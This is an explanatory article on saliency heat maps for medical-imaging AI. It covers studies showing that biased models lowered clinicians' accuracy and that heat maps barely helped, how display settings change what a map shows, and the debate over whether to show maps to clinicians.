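AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the clinicians' accuracy, which was 73% at baseline.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding the maps recovered only 2.2 of those points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Clinicians would have done better to ignore the biased model. Most of the drop in accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that they more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

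The maps should have made the fault easy to see. The example map for the pneumonia bias in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* comes from a network that the researchers trained to predict age, so it is bright on bones outside the lungs. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the maps for the heart failure bias highlighted body fat. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions. A network that had learned a shortcut in real use would probably also use some evidence from the lungs, and its maps would look less wrong than these.

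Accuracy doesn't show why the maps failed. Some clinicians may have noticed the odd maps and followed the predictions anyway, like the people who recommended the faulty dog classifier. Others may not have known what an odd map could mean, since 66.7% of participants were unaware that AI can be systematically biased by patient demographics. The study was also an online survey, and its participants were not radiologists, who might read the maps better.

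### Types of explanation

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two types of explanation for AI advice on chest radiographs. Local explanations pointed to an area of the radiograph, as a heat map does, while global ones showed similar images from earlier cases. The study included 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*). Each read eight radiographs with advice from a simulated assistant that was about as accurate as an expert (AuntMinnie, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*).

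The type of explanation affected the physicians' diagnostic performance and trust even when they weren't aware of it, so asking clinicians whether a map influenced them is a poor way to find out. Because the assistant was simulated, the study shows how physicians react to a marked area, but not whether a real network's map is faithful. Their reactions are still a reason to worry about plausible maps that are wrong.

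An explanation can expose some kinds of error but not others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* looked at cancer staging, which combines the size of a tumour with its spread to lymph nodes and other organs. In interviews, radiologists described one explanation format that let them check individual lesions. The paper reports that this format raised their confidence when it matched what they saw and lowered it when it exposed an error. But it didn't help them check how the system had combined the lesions into a stage.

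Reviews find no consistent benefit from explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of performance, of which 5 found that explanations helped, 6 found no effect and 2 found that they made performance worse. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reports that explanations increased trust in 4 of 7 medical imaging studies. More trust is an improvement only when the advice is right, and in two studies from the first review, explanations of incorrect advice did lower clinicians' trust.

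### How the display changes the map

The software settings that turn attributions into colours can change which region a reader notices. Suppose a pneumonia map has three areas. A hospital marker covers one cell with an attribution of 0.9, an opacity in the lung covers 5 × 5 cells with 0.2 each, and a patch of clear lung covers another 5 × 5 cells with −0.1 each. The table shows each area's colour strength as a percentage of full colour.

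| Display | Marker | Opacity | Clear lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed values, scaled to this map's maximum | 100% red | 22% red | 11% blue |
| Negative values dropped | 100% red | 22% red | None |
| Only values above 30% of the maximum | 100% red | None | None |
| Negative values dropped, averaged over 3 × 3 cells and rescaled | 50% red | 100% red | None |
| Signed values, on a scale shared with a map whose maximum is 4.5 | 20% red | 4% red | 2% blue |

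With the 30% threshold, the network seems to use only the marker, but smoothing the same numbers makes it seem to use mainly the lung. Each picture is partly right, because the marker has the largest attribution per cell but the opacity contributes more in total (25 × 0.2 = 5.0). A developer can keep the signed numbers and add them up by region, which a clinician cannot do with only the finished picture.

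An outline or box can hide a marker completely. To locate objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the values above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. In the example, the marker and the opacity both pass this threshold, but the box would contain only the opacity.

Colours don't have fixed meanings either. In the maps from the Michigan study, blue marks the edges of a yellow area, where the attribution fades, not evidence against the class. In one figure in the Grad-CAM paper, red marks high values on the Grad-CAM maps, while blue marks evidence for the class on the occlusion maps beside them. Anyone who shows a map should also show a labelled colour scale.

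In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians saw a heat map only if the model's score was above 50 out of 100. If a shortcut, such as an outpatient clinic's marker, wrongly lowered the score enough for the model to miss a disease, clinicians would not see the map that might reveal the shortcut.

Even an unaltered display can mislead, because people see shapes more easily than rankings. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of clothing pictures from two networks, one trained on such pictures and the other a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. With integrated gradients, the maps had a structural similarity of 0.67, but the rank correlation between their pixels was about zero. Both maps showed a similar garment, but their rankings of which pixels mattered most were almost unrelated.

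### The dispute over maps at the bedside

Borra and colleagues argue for giving clinicians explanations of a model's predictions. An explanation lets physicians check a prediction against medical knowledge and notice when a network relies on artefacts or on one institution's practices. Physicians are also accountable for their decisions, and they can't justify or contest advice they don't understand. According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review.

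The title of Ghassemi and colleagues' 2021 paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, sums up the opposing view. Jabbour and colleagues' results support it, because clinicians were supposed to catch the biased model and didn't. In an editorial on the study, quoted by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine over one's own judgment. They expect time pressure to make it worse.

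Clinicians also need a diagnosis, which a map can't provide. If the map highlights the bones, a careful reader learns to distrust the score but still doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia.

The study is stronger evidence against relying on maps as a safeguard than against showing them, since accuracy was slightly higher with maps for both models. If its averages held in a hospital, a model without maps would lower overall accuracy once more than about 20% of cases had biased predictions (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20). With maps, the limit would be about 33% (4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) = 0.33). These limits are rough because the differences between the groups with and without maps were small.

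The case for giving maps to developers is stronger than the case for giving them to clinicians. A developer can rule out a false alarm with one intervention test, but a false alarm can lead a clinician to reject a correct diagnosis. When Selvaraju and colleagues saw signs of gender bias in the maps from their doctor and nurse classifier, they could correct the training data and retrain the network, whereas a clinician who saw one of those maps could only have distrusted one prediction.

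Jabbour recommends that researchers look for biased behaviour before a model goes into use. Developers who find a bias they can't remove could describe it to clinicians in words, for example that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80. Even a written warning may not be enough. In the 2022 dog study, participants who had a warning and SmoothGrad maps still gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3.
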